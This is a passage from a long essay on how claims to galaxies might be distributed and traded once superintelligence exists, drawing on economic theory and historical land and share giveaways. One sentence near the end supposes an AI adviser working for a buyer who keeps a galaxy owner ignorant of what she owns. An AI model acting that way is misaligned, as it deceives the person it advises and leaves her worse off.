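Jim Buhler has generalized Hanson's argument into what he calls the Grabby Values Selection Thesis. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so we should expect the civilizations and AI systems that control the most resources to have those values, other things being equal. This selection can happen between civilizations, because those that expand more readily get more territory. It can also happen within one civilization. Unless something fixes the civilization's values early, Buhler expects selection within it to be much stronger, because there is more time and variety for selection to act on.

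Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is unsure how much it matters. Shulman and Christiano's argument is the main reason to think the effect could be small. If nearly every long-term goal is easier to reach with more galaxies, someone who loves expansion for its own sake has little advantage over someone who needs the room for something else.

People could also end up with fewer galaxies because of what they refuse to do to get them. Suppose the fastest probes needed control programs that could suffer. The Locusts would build them. The Eudaimonians would have to accept the suffering or use slower probes, and if those probes were 1% slower, the Eudaimonians would be confined to the ball 500 light years in radius. Buhler's own example is a people who dislike causing "space pollution". He also imagines careful expanders who join a reckless project to make it safer. The project pushes out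 anyone who slows it down, so only those who have stopped objecting stay.

So a race probably selects only weakly among ultimate aims but strongly against scruples about how to run it. It selects even more strongly against contentment. People who want only one comfortable star will not be at the frontier unless they claim galaxies to sell them.

### What would stop the selection

Hanson (2003) thought that only "a unified control over the universe" could end selection over the long run. But nightwatchman AIs might be enough to end the race for resources if they enforced claims that people had agreed on in advance, because no one would then gain by building a faster ship.

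Secure ownership would probably speed up selection for patience. The patient investor in the table needs five centuries in which nobody takes her property, and a system that protected claims for billions of years would give her far longer. Preventing Hanson's wildfire could therefore lead to the concentration that Trammell and Patel describe. They think a steeply progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become more generous than they have ever been. A ban on selling or borrowing against one's original share would at least leave everyone with that share, although savers could still get richer from what it produced.

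A civilization could instead agree to limit expansion by setting a top speed or a date before which nobody may leave. Hanson (2008) wrote that which kinds of colonists prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg thinks that era ends when the settlers lose contact with one another, because they could no longer agree on new rules.

Those who wait for an agreement may not lose much ground. On a trip of a billion light years, travelling faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so for a while better engines might offset the wait. But the agreement has to include everyone. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested to Hanson in 1998 that regions that coordinated internally might race only at their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long.

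If patience decides who gets the surplus, the outcome still depends on what patient people want. Christiano was hopeful because he expected narrowly selfish wants to die out with the people who held them. He guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. But he based this mostly on the academics and intellectuals he knew, and he admitted they might not be typical. Even altruists vary in patience. Of 377 people in the effective altruism community who answered a survey question requested by Trammell, 44% said they didn't discount the future at all just because it comes later, while 10% discounted it by at least 5% a year.

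Selfish people can be patient too. Someone who expects to live for a billion years, or who wants shrines to himself to stand after he is gone, has as much reason to save as any altruist. A sect that is certain of a false doctrine may be more patient than people who have doubts. In Hanson's model, the colonists who follow the expanding wave have what he calls infinite patience. They value a landing at the frontier a billion years from now as much as one today, and they use up common resources the whole way there.

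## Selling claims to those who want more

When property is secure and nobody can win a galaxy by getting there first, anyone who wants more than her share has to buy it from the people who hold the rest. Those people don't want much, so she has to find something they do want to offer in exchange.

### What a buyer can offer

A buyer can make attractive offers even if she is no richer than the sellers, because the same resources are worth different amounts to different people. Suppose a claim will yield 100 units of goods in 200 years. An owner who discounts the future at 3% a year values the claim at about 0.27 units today, while a buyer who discounts it at 1% values it at nearly 14. If the buyer gives the owner 5 units now for the claim, they both gain.

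People also differ in how much they value distant resources. Someone who means to spend her life on Earth has no use for a galaxy 5 million or 10 billion light years away. An altruist may value either as much as a nearby galaxy, since people could be happy in any of them. The altruist could offer her share of the Milky Way, between 12 and 50 stars, in exchange for distant galaxies.

Buyers can also take over risks. A probe might fail, another civilization might have got there first, or a later government might cancel the title. Suppose a claim to one galaxy has a 50% chance of turning out worthless. To someone with linear wants, the claim is worth as much as a guaranteed half galaxy. An owner with satiable wants on the scale of a tenth of a galaxy would swap it for a guaranteed 0.07 of a galaxy, so both would gain from a sale at any price between those two amounts.

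### One claim each and $60,000 to spend

In a simplified example, each of 8 billion people holds one claim. One person in 1,000 wants more without limit, and the other 999 will sell at the right price. Each buyer has $60,000, roughly the world's average wealth per person today.

There are 999 claims on sale for every buyer, so if buyers spend everything they have, they can pay about $60 for each claim. In general, if a fraction f of people are buyers and each has a budget B, the highest price at which every claim can sell is B·f/(1 − f). If sellers insist on more, some claims go unsold.

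| Price sellers insist on | Claims each buyer can afford | Share of sellers' claims that change hands |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 999 | all |
| $600 | 100 | 10% |
| $6,000 | 10 | 1% |
| $60,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

The number of buyers greatly affects how many claims they get only when sellers have a reserve price. If one person in a million wants more, buyers can offer just six cents a claim. If sellers hold out for $600, the buyers will get about one claim in 10,000.

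It is hard to say whether people would sell their claims for $60. Someone who is sure she will never want a galaxy loses nothing by selling, but she may suspect that a claim strangers are so keen to buy is worth more.

General economic growth doesn't solve the buyers' problem. If everyone became 200 times richer, buyers could pay $12,000 a claim, but that would still be 0.1% of a seller's wealth. At Layard and colleagues' elasticity of 1.26, the $12,000 would add about a quarter as much to her well-being as $60 adds now.

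The buyers could pay more if they started out richer than other people, which seems likely for those who enjoy accumulating wealth. If they owned a tenth of the world's roughly $500 trillion in assets, they could pay about $6,250 for each claim.

### Paying with what the claims yield

Buyers might be able to borrow against claims, as people do with houses. If claims sell for $600 each, a buyer with $60,000 can pay outright for only 100 of the 999. All 999 would cost $599,400, but if she had to put down only a tenth of that, she would need $59,940 and could buy them all.

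She has to repay the other $540 per claim from what the claim produces. Suppose each claim yields goods worth $100 a year forever, starting after a delay, and lenders want a 5% return.

| Years before the yield starts | Value today of the whole yield | Most a buyer could pay, with her $60 | Share of the yield she must give up at a price of $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,228 | $1,288 | 44% |
| 20 | $754 | $814 | 72% |
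| 50 | $174 | $234 | not enough |
| 100 | $15 | $75 | not enough |

The loan works only if the yield starts within about 27 years, so it might suit an asteroid mine. Nothing useful will come back from a distant galaxy soon enough for a lender on Earth, since even light from Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to arrive. A ship sent to the farthest reachable galaxies could never return, because the expansion of the universe will carry them away too fast.

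A buyer with a limited budget can offer the seller a say over part of the galaxy instead of money. She takes over the claim and runs 1% of the galaxy however the seller likes, perhaps as a wilderness or as a home for copies of the seller. Since she needs no money for this, she can make the same deal with any number of owners, but only if they want something done in a place they will never see.

Such sellers would want to settle the terms before any ship left. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks this is the easiest time for people with different values to divide the universe. They could take separate regions, or agree on what the probes should build and send the same mixture everywhere, which would remove the temptation to grab extra territory. Renegotiating later would be slow, because a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies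 that includes ours, would need 110 million years to hear from its farthest members and send back a decision. But an early settlement assumes that machines can keep to the agreed goals for billions of years.

Checking on a buyer would also be hard. Forethought points out that, from space, a computer running blissful minds would look much like one running copies of the seller. Tomasik suggests putting supporters of each side in every galaxy to watch each other, though one side might still get rid of the other long before news reached Earth.

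Buyers paying in ordinary goods may struggle to make a deal at any point. In the early years, sellers are poor enough to want such goods, but buyers have few to offer. Later, buyers may each own the output of a dozen stars, but sellers may own as much and have little need for what buyers offer.

### What a galaxy might cost

A 2026 estimate puts the price of an average galaxy at between $250 and $25,000, to be invested in the stock market now and spent whenever the galaxies go on sale. The upper figure assumes that all the reachable galaxies together are worth as much as everything people own today, or $500 trillion for 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. Counting only the roughly $260 trillion in assets that people could readily invest gives $13,000 per galaxy.

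The lower figure rests on a guess about politics. If all the galaxies sold for less than 1% of the world's assets, whoever held power a thousand years later might call the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the owners' probes. A price under $250 would therefore suggest either that almost nobody wanted galaxies or that buyers didn't expect to keep them.

The sale to one person in 1,000 fails this test because those buyers own only about 0.1% of the world's assets. At 2.5 galaxies a claim, $60 a claim comes to $24 a galaxy, about a tenth of the lower bound. If a small minority bought everything with its own savings, the price might be too low for the rest of the world to respect the sale.

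The upper bound is less well supported. If people came to value galaxies at ten times everything else they owned, the price would be $250,000. Prices would also vary with distance. If a galaxy's value depended on staying in touch with the rest of civilization, nearby galaxies would cost more and those on the edge would cost almost nothing.

The estimate assumes that an ordinary investor's money can grow as fast as the world's wealth until the sale. Sceptics object that large fortunes left unattended tend to pass before long to their managers or to revolutionaries. They also argue that capital earns its return because production needs it, and that it might stop earning much if machines could build almost anything from a set of instructions. One answer is that whoever controls more matter and energy will have more military power, so ownership will still have some value. But that is a reason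 to expect strong owners to do well, and it gives little reason to expect the same for someone with $25,000 in an index fund.

### When a higher offer is worth nothing

A higher price adds little to the comfort of a seller who already has nearly all she wants. If her comfort follows the satiable curve 1 − e^(−W/s), where W is her wealth and s is the scale of her needs, no payment can add more than e^(−W/s). When she owns 5s, even an unlimited payment adds at most 0.7% of her maximum comfort. When she owns 20s, it adds about two billionths.

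Suppose she would also slightly prefer her galaxy to hold happy people rather than a stranger's shrines, and the difference matters a millionth as much to her as all her comforts. While she owns 5s, the shrine builder can easily outbid an altruist. Once she owns more than about 14s, she would rather give the galaxy to the altruist for nothing than sell it to the shrine builder at any price, even though her preference is no stronger than before.

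That might please altruists, but an owner's faint preferences may not be kind. She might favour a buyer who shares her religion, comes from her home town, or ran an advertisement that made her laugh. If she has no preference, the galaxy may go to whoever asked first. Buyers would still compete, but by persuading owners instead of paying them.

A higher offer can still sway a seller who wants to spend money on something besides comfort. If the shrine builder offered her two galaxies for one, she could give both to the altruist and get more happy people than by refusing the trade. The argument therefore works only if sellers no longer want anything that money can buy, for themselves or for anyone else. It also fails for an owner who cares about her rank, because she always wants more money than her neighbours have.

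Tomasik describes research, much of it by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, on sacred values, which people refuse to put a price on. When someone offers cash to give up such a value, people often become less willing to compromise. They are more willing to compromise when the other side gives up something sacred too. A shrine builder dealing with a galaxy owner who held such values would do better to promise that nobody would ever suffer in her galaxy than to raise his bid.

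### Markets with sated consumers

Economists have studied the same difficulty in ordinary markets. In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published the classic proof that some set of prices will balance supply and demand. The proof assumes that every consumer always wants more of something. Consumers who want nothing more leave income unspent, and then such prices may not exist.

When some people want little and others want as much as they can get, there may be no price at which supply equals demand. Suppose Ann and Ben own one galaxy each. Ann wants only half a galaxy, while Ben wants as much as he can get. At any price above zero, Ann offers her spare half for sale, but Ben has nothing to pay with except the galaxy he already owns, so nobody buys it. At a price of zero, Ben wants infinitely many galaxies.

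The solution is to let Ben spend what Ann leaves unspent. With half a galaxy's worth of extra income, he buys the spare half and the market clears. In general, each person i chooses the best bundle of goods x she can afford subject to

p·x ≤ p·e + d,

where p stands for the prices, e is what she started with and d is a dividend, zero or more, out of income that other people don't use. If 999 people out of 1,000 each want only a hundredth of a claim, their unspent income lets the remaining person end up with 99% of the total.

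Jacques Drèze and Heinz Müller developed a version of this idea in *Optimality Properties of Rationing Schemes* (1980), which gives consumers coupons to spend as a second currency in markets where prices can't adjust. Robert Aumann and Drèze extended the approach to markets with sated consumers in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* (1986). Andreu Mas-Colell took it up again in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences* (1992), where he called the extra spending power "slack".

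If a seller takes $60 for her claim and leaves the money in the bank forever, she has given the claim away, because other people can have the goods that the $60 would have bought. This is true even if nobody announces the dividend or thinks of it as a gift.

The theory gives much less guidance on who should get the dividends. If Ben has a rival with equally open-ended wants, the market clears however they divide Ann's spare half-galaxy, so the division is a political choice. Mas-Colell's slack is the same for everyone, so an altruist and a shrine builder would get the same amount. Aumann and Drèze started from the Shapley value, which bases each trader's share on what she adds on average to the groups she might join. In large markets, the resulting dividends never shrink as a trader's own resources grow, so a rich shrine builder could get more than a poor altruist.

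### Bargaining over everything at once

People might also settle everything in a single deal. Suppose two parties divide a total of 1, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One has linear wants and the other needs very little. The split under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, depends heavily on how the contented party's wants level off. In the table, the scale of her needs, s, is one millionth of the total. In the last column, she is replaced by 999 people like her, who all have to agree.

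| Value of a share x to the contented party | Her share against one linear party | Linear party's share against 999 like her |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to its maximum at s, then stops | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| 1 − e^(−x/s) | 0.0014% | 98.6% |
| ln(1 + x/s) | 8.1% | 0.7% |

In the top row, she gets exactly s and the linear party gets everything else. With logarithmic utility, she gets 81,000 times as much, although her needs are on the same tiny scale, because she always wants a little more. Each party's share is proportional to the percentage by which its utility rises when its share rises by 1%. That rise is always 1% for the linear party, and it is still about 0.09% for someone with logarithmic utility who already has 8% of everything.

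The number of people matters a lot here. The 999 people in the bottom row each have a veto, and together they hold the linear party to 0.7% of the total, although that is still about seven times an equal share. In a market, a buyer can walk away from a stubborn owner and deal with the next one. A buyer facing people with logarithmic wants would therefore much prefer a market to a deal that everyone must sign.

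The result also depends on what happens if talks fail. Tomasik thinks compromises inevitably reflect power, so the terms each side gets depend on its chance of winning a fight. Suppose two parties have even chances of winning everything, and one of them needs only a millionth of the total. If they fight, she has a 50% chance of getting nothing, and he gets half the total on average. If she takes her millionth and leaves him the rest, she is certain to get all she wants, and he gets almost twice what he could expect from fighting.

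Deals can also work because people care about different features of the same thing. In Tomasik's example, conservationists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning a struggle for control, so if winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth 0, each can expect 50. If they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the conservationists would miss least, the deal might be worth 60 points to each side.

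Compromise fails with someone who values twice the resources more than twice as much. Tomasik imagines a person who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half the maximum, so she would rather fight for everything at even odds than accept half. He thinks such people are rare.

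A strong party may not need to bargain with most owners. A commenter replying to *on owning galaxies* argues that an AI company's chief executive who wanted to rule everything would have to buy off only the people who could stop him, a far smaller group than all the world's property owners. A party can also get better terms by threatening to make the other side worse off if talks fail.

### The AI 2040 plan

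The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) includes a market in space claims as part of a much larger plan. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to build superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario mainly as a recommendation, but lists its plan for governing space under speculative analysis. Elsewhere, the AI Futures Project calls the whole scenario "the least bad plan we currently know of".

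In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources and can sell them for assets on Earth. Rich people can therefore buy other people's galaxies, and the distribution of wealth from before superintelligence carries over into the ownership of space. The epilogue acknowledges this and presents it as an acceptable tradeoff for a future in which even the poorest people are rich by today's standards.

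The plan also discusses some ways to limit buyers. Its space supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. The epilogue suggests reserving 10% for people who have behaved altruistically. Bans on slavery and torture would limit what any buyer could do.

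In the scenario, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. Starting from $60,000, that makes $12 million. In most of the countries that Bain and Bongiorno surveyed, a majority of people wanted less than that for their ideal life. If they meant it, many owners of claims would already be content, and buyers would struggle to tempt them with money.

### A ban on selling

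In July 2026 a critic of the plan argued that claims don't have to be tradable and proposed giving everyone a share of space that they could never sell, borrow against or lease out for a thousand years. Similar legal limits already exist. Most countries ban people from selling their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The critic also pointed to Russia's privatization in the 1990s, when many people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control.

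One reason to ban these sales is that people may sell before they know what they will want. A seller's open-ended wants may appear only once she is rich, and by then someone else owns the galaxy she sold. More resources might also let her live longer. A waiting period helps only if it lasts until she is rich enough to find out what she wants.

The critic also worries about how people will behave before superintelligence arrives. If they expect their wealth at that moment to fix their place forever, they will take reckless risks to get richer and resist safety measures that might slow them down. The supplement acknowledges a similar danger in dividing space by bargaining power. A ban on selling claims would weaken the incentive, because people could not use their wealth to buy a second share.

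The critic also proposes leaving most of space unallocated. People would divide only the resources within 1,000 light years now, and later generations would hold a contest or a civic process to allocate each further shell, 1,000 light years thick. That would allow more than ten million rounds before reachable space ran out, with a chance to correct mistakes in each. But people could try to win later rounds by cloning themselves. The critic would count a person's clones as one claimant, though that wouldn't stop parents from raising children to share a single aim.

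A ban on selling claims would leave most of them unused if most people really are content with a small share. If 999 of 1,000 people each want only a hundredth of a claim, about 989 claims would sit idle. If the remaining person is an altruist, they could fill only one claim with happy people instead of 990. Forethought thinks that some kind of trade or compromise is the most likely route to a mostly great future, and a ban would prevent much of it. Someone who expects the main buyers to be cruel might still think a ban worthwhile.

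The critic doubts that much would sit idle, because owners could at least mine their share and send the output home. That might work for asteroids, but not for galaxies whose output will never reach Earth. A ban on selling claims would also be hard to enforce. An owner could tell her probes to follow a friend's plans and later receive a generous present from the friend, and a court would have to decide whether that was a sale.

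A narrower rule could forbid selling claims but allow giving them away, much as many countries let people donate a kidney but not sell one. Contented owners would lose almost nothing, since they had little use for the money. They could keep their galaxies or give them to whoever had the plan they liked best. The shrine builder could no longer outbid the altruist, even for the claims of people who still wanted money, though he might persuade more owners to give him theirs.

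## What land frontiers and share giveaways show

Governments have given farmland and shares in factories to millions of people, sometimes with the right to sell and sometimes without it. The results are a rough test of two ideas in the surplus argument: that open resources go to the people who want them most, and that claims shared across a whole population soon belong to a few people.

People already lived on most of the land, and governments took it by force or through treaties that the owners signed under threat. Georgia evicted the Creeks and the Cherokees to make room for white settlers. The Oklahoma land that the federal government raffled in 1901 had been reservations of the Kiowa, Comanche, Apache, Wichita and Caddo peoples. The National Park Service's *History and Culture*, a page that celebrates the homesteaders, describes the land they settled as "long inhabited by indigenous cultures".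 These cases show how newcomers divided land among themselves after governments had removed its owners. Distant galaxies may have no inhabitants to remove, though nobody can tell yet.

### Who took up the land

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim 160 acres of public land for a small fee and own it after living there and farming it for five years. The National Park Service puts the total at about 4 million claims and 270 million acres, a tenth of the United States. It also says that more than half of the homesteaders stayed long enough to get their title. That share may be too high, because 270 million acres makes about 1.7 million farms of 160 acres, or 42% of the claims. By either estimate, a very large number of people wanted land enough to file for it but never got it. Drought or a lack of money for tools could end a claim however much the settler wanted the farm.

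Most homesteaders also wanted a limited amount of land. A family that hoped to feed itself from 160 acres would be content with that much but didn't have it yet. The law suited such families because it capped each claim and required the claimant to live on it. Anyone who wanted ten thousand acres had to get round the law. Speculators paid other people to file claims and hand over the land, and a clause that let claimants buy their title after six months made this quicker.

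Scholars disagree about how far these large buyers won out over small settlers. *Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) cites the historian Paul Gates, who thought that small settlers were short of capital and that "frontier estate builders" probably outbid, outmanoeuvred or bought out many of them. It also cites evidence that farm workers in the Midwest were about as likely to own no land in 1880 as in 1860, despite two decades of nearly free land.

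In Oklahoma the government tried two ways of choosing among claimants. One was a race for homesteads from a starting line, first held on 22 April 1889. According to Z94, a local radio station, over 50,000 people turned up for about 12,000 homesteads, about four for each. Some, known as Sooners, had sneaked in early to hide near the best plots. More runs followed. The Citizen Potawatomi Nation's *Native land rights and the land runs of 1891* (2020) describes fights, shootings and cheating. In it, Kelli Mosteller, a tribal historian, says "Land greed made the worst of human nature come out." A run favours people who want land badly, but it favours people with fast horses and few scruples at least as much.

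The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* says the government switched to a lottery in 1901, hoping to avoid the chaos, lawsuits and violence of the runs. Nearly 170,000 people registered in under three weeks. The Oklahoma Historical Society's *El Reno Homesteader Filings* counts 13,000 tracts, so there were about thirteen people for each tract, three times the ratio in 1889. The population had grown and travel had become easier, so the change of rule can't explain all of the increase. But registering was much easier than racing, and it gave someone with a passing interest in a farm the same chance as someone who had wanted one for years.

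Companies wanted far more land than families did, and they usually got it from a ruler. In 1670 Charles II of England granted the Hudson's Bay Company all the land whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay, about 1.5 million square miles, although other people lived there and few Europeans had seen it. The company wanted furs and had little use for the land itself. Two centuries later, under pressure from British ministers, it gave up the territory to Canada for £300,000 and a twentieth of the fertile part. The cash came to about a penny for every thirteen acres, the sort of price the surplus argument predicts when owners have no plans for what they own.

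Other companies wanted land only to resell it. *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, also by Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), describes the Yazoo scandal of the 1790s, in which several firms bribed a majority of Georgia's legislature to let them divide and sell vast stretches of the frontier. How much the firms would have enjoyed owning the land did not affect the outcome.

Religious groups fit the claim about wanting better. After mobs drove the Mormons out of Missouri and Illinois, their first parties reached the Great Salt Lake valley in 1847. Utes and Shoshones lived in the region, but few other settlers wanted such dry country. The church lent poor converts the fare from Europe, organized irrigation, and in 1849 proposed a state that would have covered most of the land between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada. A small group with an unusual aim had taken the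 region, but it could not keep it on its own terms. Congress created a smaller territory in 1850, and in 1887 it dissolved the church as a legal body and ordered much of its property seized. The church gave up polygamy three years later.

### Frontier people and frontier life

In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that the frontier had made Americans individualistic. Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020), in *Frontier Culture*, tested this by tracking the line of settlement from 1790 to 1890 and calculating how long each county was both near it and thinly populated. They measured individualism using children's names, which were available in old census records, on the theory that parents who care less about fitting in choose less common names.

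People in frontier counties were more likely to have uncommon names, and people in the counties that spent longest on the frontier are still more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution. These counties might have differed from others anyway, perhaps because of their soil or climate. The researchers therefore also used changes in national immigration, which moved the frontier faster in some decades than in others for reasons that had little to do with the places it passed through.

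There is evidence that individualistic people were more likely to move to the frontier, and also that living there made people more individualistic. Selective migration therefore explains only part of the frontier's individualism. That part mildly supports the surplus argument, since open land attracted an unusual set of people. But the evidence uses uncommon names to measure individualism, and these are a poor measure of how much land someone wants, because many individualists would have been happy with one farm.

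The effect of frontier life itself is harder to fit into the argument, which sorts people by the wants they already have. If settling a frontier changes people, the owners of distant galaxies may come to want things that neither they nor the sellers had in mind at the time of the sale.

### Georgia's lotteries

After the Yazoo scandal, Georgia's politicians looked for a tamper-proof way to give out land. They had surveyors divide each new area into equal lots. Officials then filled one barrel with the names of eligible people and another with slips for the lots, plus enough blanks to make the numbers match, and drew from both at once. Between 1805 and the early 1830s, the state gave away almost three-quarters of its territory this way.

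The 1832 lottery for Cherokee land resembles an equal division of galaxies in some respects. About 97% of eligible white men entered. Roughly one in five won, and the average prize was worth about as much as the median man's total wealth. Winners didn't have to farm the land or visit it, and they could sell it at once.

Many lottery winners seem to have sold their land. Bleakley and Ferrie report that in four counties distributed by lottery in the 1820s, only 12% of landowners had won the parcel they occupied. In *Peopling the Land by Lottery?*, Weiman (1991) found that large slaveholders in western Georgia had better access to the new land market than small farmers did. They often bought the best cotton land before they were ready to move there, which pushed small farmers onto poorer soil. The slaveholders may well have wanted land more than other people did, but they also had the money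 and contacts to get it, and they planned to work it with enslaved people who had no claim to anything.

Lot sizes changed far more slowly than ownership. Bleakley and Ferrie compared lottery counties with nearby counties, mostly in neighbouring states, where people had obtained land in other ways. If the surveyors had made lots in one area an acre larger than in another, the average farm there was still about an acre larger 50 to 80 years later. The effect took 150 years to disappear. In one district with good records, four in ten parcels were still exactly their original size 34 years after the draw. In two other districts, more than half and 85% of parcels, respectively, were the original size or an exact multiple of it. Some families built up estates, but the land as a whole did not pass to a handful of owners.

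One reason is that a farm works best in one piece, so a farmer who wants to expand has to deal with her neighbours. Suppose the ideal farm has 200 acres and two neighbours have 190 each. The loss from having the wrong size grows roughly with the square of the error, so each loses 10², or 100 units. If one of them buys 10 acres from the other, her loss falls to zero and his rises to 20², or 400. She gains 100 and he loses 300, so no price would suit both. If she tries to buy whole farms instead, the last neighbour can hold out for a very high price.

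Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that these wrongly sized farms still reduced land values by about 20% in 1880. A buyer who wants to fill ten thousand galaxies with happy people would have less trouble of this kind, because the galaxies don't need to be next to one another. If one owner refuses to sell, she can buy from another far away. Claims to galaxies could therefore concentrate much faster than Georgia's farms did.

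Some of the winners who sold seem to have been content, like the sellers in the surplus argument, and not just poor. They already had homes elsewhere and didn't want to move to the frontier. Eighteen years after the 1832 draw, winners were only two percentage points more likely than losers to live in the Cherokee area. On average, winners also kept the value of their prize. Bleakley and Ferrie traced entrants to the 1850 census and found that winners were about $700 richer than losers, close to the value of a parcel.

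The poorest third of winners, however, were no richer than the poorest third of losers. They had been as likely as other winners to collect their land, but whatever they got for it was gone. Bleakley and Ferrie suspect that they were less patient, took worse risks or lacked the skills to run a farm, but can't tell which from the data. Some early sellers must also have accepted a discount, since the Cherokees were fighting the eviction in court and nobody knew when a buyer could move in. Selling could therefore be sensible for a man with a farm near Savannah but a lasting loss for a labourer who spent the money within a year.

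### Russia's vouchers

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. The Los Angeles Times (1994) put its face value at 10,000 rubles, then about $32. Roughly 148 million people were eligible, so the vouchers' total face value was less than $5 billion. Holders could use them to buy shares in their own employer, bid at public auctions or invest in a fund. They could also sell them for cash, including at street stalls. Any voucher still unused by the middle of 1994 became worthless.

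In a poll commissioned by a television programme shortly before the deadline, 46% of respondents had invested their vouchers, 30% had sold them, and 24% had given them away or done nothing (The Moscow Times, *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*).

The people who sold their vouchers were not content with what they had. Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992 alone, destroying most families' savings. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* adds that sellers had no faith in the scheme and preferred a few rubles at once to a gamble. Anyone would have found it hard to judge what they were giving up. In the spring of 1994 the price of a voucher fell from nearly 50,000 rubles to 20,000 in under ten weeks, then rose by nearly 16,000 in one day because the mayor of Moscow had changed his mind about vouchers.

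The 24% are harder to interpret. Some perhaps had no interest in owning part of a factory, and a few may have been generous to relatives. But people also neglect a claim when they think it is worthless, so apathy about it is weak evidence that they have all they want.

Investing vouchers through funds didn't give people much control either. *Voucher Privatization Funds* calculates that these funds, which pooled the vouchers of ordinary investors, collected 23.2% of all vouchers but received only 5.7% of the ownership of privatized firms. The funds had to buy shares at open auctions, while workers and managers could buy shares in their own firms at closed auctions, where prices were much lower. Under the option that most firms chose, workers and managers could take a majority of the voting shares. A voucher was therefore worth several times more to a factory director than to a retired teacher.

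Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who studied the programme while it was under way, were struck by the low market value of Russian firms. Small shareholders had good reason to doubt that managers would ever pay them a dividend. Outsiders who expect insiders to keep the profits will sell their shares for very little, and the insiders can then buy them.

The oligarchs, the few businessmen who came to own much of Russia's economy, got many of their most valuable oil and metals companies through a scheme called loans for shares. In 1995, banks lent the government money against its stakes in large companies. The government didn't repay the loans, and the banks arranged auctions that they or their allies won. Many Russians blame the earlier vouchers for the oligarchs' rise, and some future oligarchs did buy vouchers in bulk. But *Implementation of privatization after 1994* treats vouchers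 and loans for shares as separate policies with different agendas that people came to see as one corrupt process. This weakens the comparison that the critic of tradable space claims drew with Russia. A ban on selling vouchers would have protected some people from a bad bargain, but it wouldn't have prevented loans for shares, because the state still held those stakes.

### Native American allotments

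In 1887 the US Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act, which broke up reservations into private plots. A head of family typically received 160 acres or less. Tribes resisted, but the government pressured them, and by 1934 it had divided 118 of 213 reservations, according to *Dawes General Allotment Act*. To protect the new owners, the law barred them from selling their plots for 25 years.

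The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* reports that Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, though other accounts put the second figure at 52 million. About 60 million of the lost acres had never belonged to individual owners. After giving each family a plot, the government declared the rest of the reservation "surplus" and transferred it to outsiders. On either figure, at least two-thirds of the loss happened without any plot-holder deciding to sell. Most of the decline was therefore not a case of small owners selling out to larger ones.

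This history gives some reason to distrust the word "surplus." The surplus argument assumes that people decide for themselves how much is enough and give up the rest, but here officials decided how much land a Native family should need, and their estimate left a great deal of land for settlers. A future government could do the same with space by deciding that one star is enough for anyone.

The other 30 million acres or so went plot by plot. Some owners sold willingly, but many had little choice. Much of the land was too dry or too poor to farm, and *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* notes that the government often budgeted no more than $10 a person for equipment. The government also forced owners to lease out land it judged they weren't using productively. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes white buyers who used intimidation and fraud.

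The ban on selling failed as well. In 1906 Congress let the Secretary of the Interior declare an owner competent and give her full title before the 25 years were up. Project 1492 points out that this opened the land to taxation. An owner with little cash could then lose it for unpaid tax, even if she had never asked for the title or wanted to sell. Proposals to ban the sale of space claims for a thousand years have the same weakness, since whoever enforces the ban can also lift it.

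### What changes when nobody is poor

None of these giveaways left a few people owning 99% of everything, as in the galaxy calculation. Only 30% of people in the Russian poll had sold their vouchers, even though Russia had desperate sellers, buyers on street corners and a deadline. Many of Georgia's farms kept their original size for decades. The largest transfers to a few owners, or from one people to another, happened when governments disposed of land and companies that they had kept out of individual ownership.

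Very few sellers in these cases resemble a galaxy owner who would be content with a small share. The closest are the Georgia winners who already had farms, and perhaps the Hudson's Bay Company. Most of the rest needed cash, didn't know what they had or couldn't safely refuse. A rich future would remove the first reason, because nobody would need to sell a galaxy to buy food or pay a tax bill. That could make claims harder to buy than Russia's vouchers were. It could also make them easier to get, because owners who don't need money have no need to hold out for a good price. We can't tell from these cases which effect would be stronger.

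Wealth wouldn't remove the other two reasons, ignorance and threats. An owner who has never seen her galaxy knows even less about its value than a Russian worker knew about the value of a nickel mine, and an AI adviser that worked for the buyer could keep her ignorant. Rich people can also face threats. If the institutions that protect small owners are weak, the galaxies could go to the people with the best information and the most friends in government, whether or not they want them most. Slaveholders got land and factory directors got shares in this way.

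Freedom from need should affect who goes to a frontier even more. Millions of homesteaders went because they had no land and saw no other way to get it. If they had been comfortable at home, most would surely have stayed. Those who still went would have wanted something that comfort couldn't give them. A rich society's frontier would therefore probably draw fewer families looking for a farm and proportionally more groups like the Mormons, along with companies and governments that want territory for its own sake.

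## Altruists as buyers of cosmic resources

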